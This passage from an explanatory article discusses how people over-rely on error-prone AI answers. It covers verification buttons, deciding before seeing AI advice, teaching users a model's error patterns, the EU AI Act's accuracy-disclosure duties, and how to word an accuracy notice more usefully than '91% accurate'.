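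*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people found the false information less credible only if they clicked a button, and that the icon alone didn't have this effect. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so. They may have been more sceptical to begin with, though this can't explain an effect among those who had to click. People also found the false information more credible when it came from the chatty assistant.

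Every answer in this experiment was false, so a tool that made people distrust everything would have looked just as good. The researchers would have to include some right answers to show that verification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. A real verification tool would also make mistakes, and a false confirmation could be more persuasive than the original error.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

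Some systems make users give their own answer before they see the AI's, which researchers call a form of cognitive forcing. Users have to think about the question themselves, and if their answer differs from the AI's, they know where to check. An accountant who expects a profit of about £2 million will question an AI summary that puts it at £20 million, but might accept that figure without a prior estimate.

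The method works less well when people tend to make the same mistake as the AI, as the family doctors in Madrid often did. If they had then seen the AI's suggestion, the agreement would probably have made them more confident in a wrong answer. The method is also of little use to someone who has no idea how much paracetamol is safe.

Deciding first takes time, and the time needed to prevent each error rises as the AI improves. Suppose deciding first adds a minute to each of 100 questions and cuts acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 30%. If the AI is wrong on ten questions, the extra 100 minutes prevent three errors, so preventing each one takes about 33 minutes. If the AI is wrong on only one question, preventing an error takes about 333 minutes on average. That could be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but not for a restaurant recommendation.

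Users may also dislike designs that reduce over-reliance. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chose features by user satisfaction would probably remove the most effective ones.

Correct advice can also be less useful when it comes late. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic aids in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a first idea, but hardly helped if they came later. Doctors who have already settled on a diagnosis may be less easily swayed by advice, whether it is right or wrong.

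### Teaching users where a model fails

If a model made most of its mistakes on a few kinds of question, users could learn to be careful with those and trust it on the rest. In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues built a program that looked for such patterns, described them in words and taught them to users. The lessons didn't improve people's accuracy when they answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025).

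The researchers judged each pattern by two numbers. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones. A pattern such as "hard questions" might cover most errors but also include many questions the model gets right. They considered a pattern worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning at least a third of the model's answers within the pattern were wrong.

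In a set of 4,900 school maths problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The more accurate GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. A single pattern is easier to remember, but a user who learned it perfectly would still be unprepared for almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. A user who stopped using the model for a skill with an error ratio of 0.5 would give up two right answers for every wrong one they avoided, so it would be better to tell users to check those answers than to tell them not to use the model for that skill.

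Finding the patterns automatically was also difficult. The researchers used a scale from 1 to 5 to score how well computer-written descriptions matched the known patterns. Mozannar and colleagues' method never scored above 3.25, a level at which descriptions often leave out important details. Giving GPT-4o the failed questions and asking what they had in common often worked better, with scores of up to about 4.5.

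Stringham and colleagues also question how the earlier study measured success. A user might learn that a model will probably fail on a question but still not know the answer, so the user's accuracy wouldn't improve. In their own study, 20 people decided whether they would use AI for each of 20 questions, took the lesson, and then decided again. Eighteen became better at predicting when the model would fail.

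This result is promising, but the evidence for it is weak. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, they saw the same questions twice, and there was no comparison group without the lesson. People's predictions also got worse on some topics. On questions about moral scenarios, accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied lessons that didn't fit. The lessons would also need updating whenever a new version of the model changed which questions it got wrong.

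### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will require developers of "high-risk" systems to disclose how accurate they are. These include systems for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and some AI in products such as medical devices. Three of its articles bear directly on errors and over-reliance:

- Article 13 requires clear instructions that cover the system's limitations and accuracy, as the European Commission's *Article 13* page summarises it. They must also describe known circumstances that could affect the accuracy.
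- Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias and override the output.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and developers must state that level and how they measured it in the instructions.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, but an amendment in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, *Article 13* gives the date as 2 August 2028.

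The instructions are for "deployers", the organisations and professionals that use a system, so a hospital would receive the accuracy figures but its patients might never see them. A general chatbot that answers a question about paracetamol usually falls outside these rules, because whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. Chatbots do come under Article 50, which the European Commission says has applied since 2 August 2026. That article requires companies to make clear that people are dealing with an AI, but not to say how often it is wrong.

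The disclosures will be more useful if they are detailed. Because scores depend on the marking method, an accuracy figure means little without a description of the test. A hospital may learn more from the circumstances that affect accuracy than from the overall figure, for example if a tool often misses tumours in dense breast tissue. The rule on automation bias is harder to satisfy in practice. Being aware of the problem didn't reliably protect people in Vicente and Matute's experiments, or physicians trained in AI literacy.

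### Rewriting "91% accurate"

In Oumi's audit, 91% of Google's AI Overviews were correct in February 2026. If Google put "91% accurate" above its answers, users wouldn't know whether the figure applied to their question or what to do about the other 9%. A more useful notice would be:

> In February 2026, testers asked this tool difficult factual questions with fixed answers, such as names and dates. About 1 answer in 11 was wrong. Many of the correct answers also included a detail that the linked passages didn't support. The test did not cover medical advice, legal advice or breaking news. Before you rely on a name, date or number, it's best to open the link and find the sentence that confirms it. If you can't find one, it's best to check a source that wasn't written by AI.

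The date matters because the tool may have changed since the test. Describing the questions stops someone with a medical problem from assuming that the same error rate applies to their question. The warning about unsupported details gives users a reason to check more than the main answer, and the last two sentences describe how to do so. "1 in 11 wrong" replaces "91% accurate", though there is only weak evidence that this wording makes people more careful.

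Few people would read all this above every search result. Google could put the full version on a help page and show only the relevant instruction beside an answer, such as "Check this date in the linked article" or, for the paracetamol answer, "Check the daily limit on the leaflet in the box." Google wouldn't need to know that the limit was wrong, because it could show the same line beside every drug dose. Most of the doses would be right, but checking one takes only a few seconds, and a paracetamol overdose can cause liver failure.

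Knor and colleagues' results suggest that people might ignore even a specific instruction. A developer could test this by planting some errors among the answers, then showing half of its test users "91% accurate" and the other half the specific instruction. If the instruction worked, people who saw it would accept fewer wrong answers than the other group and about as many right ones.
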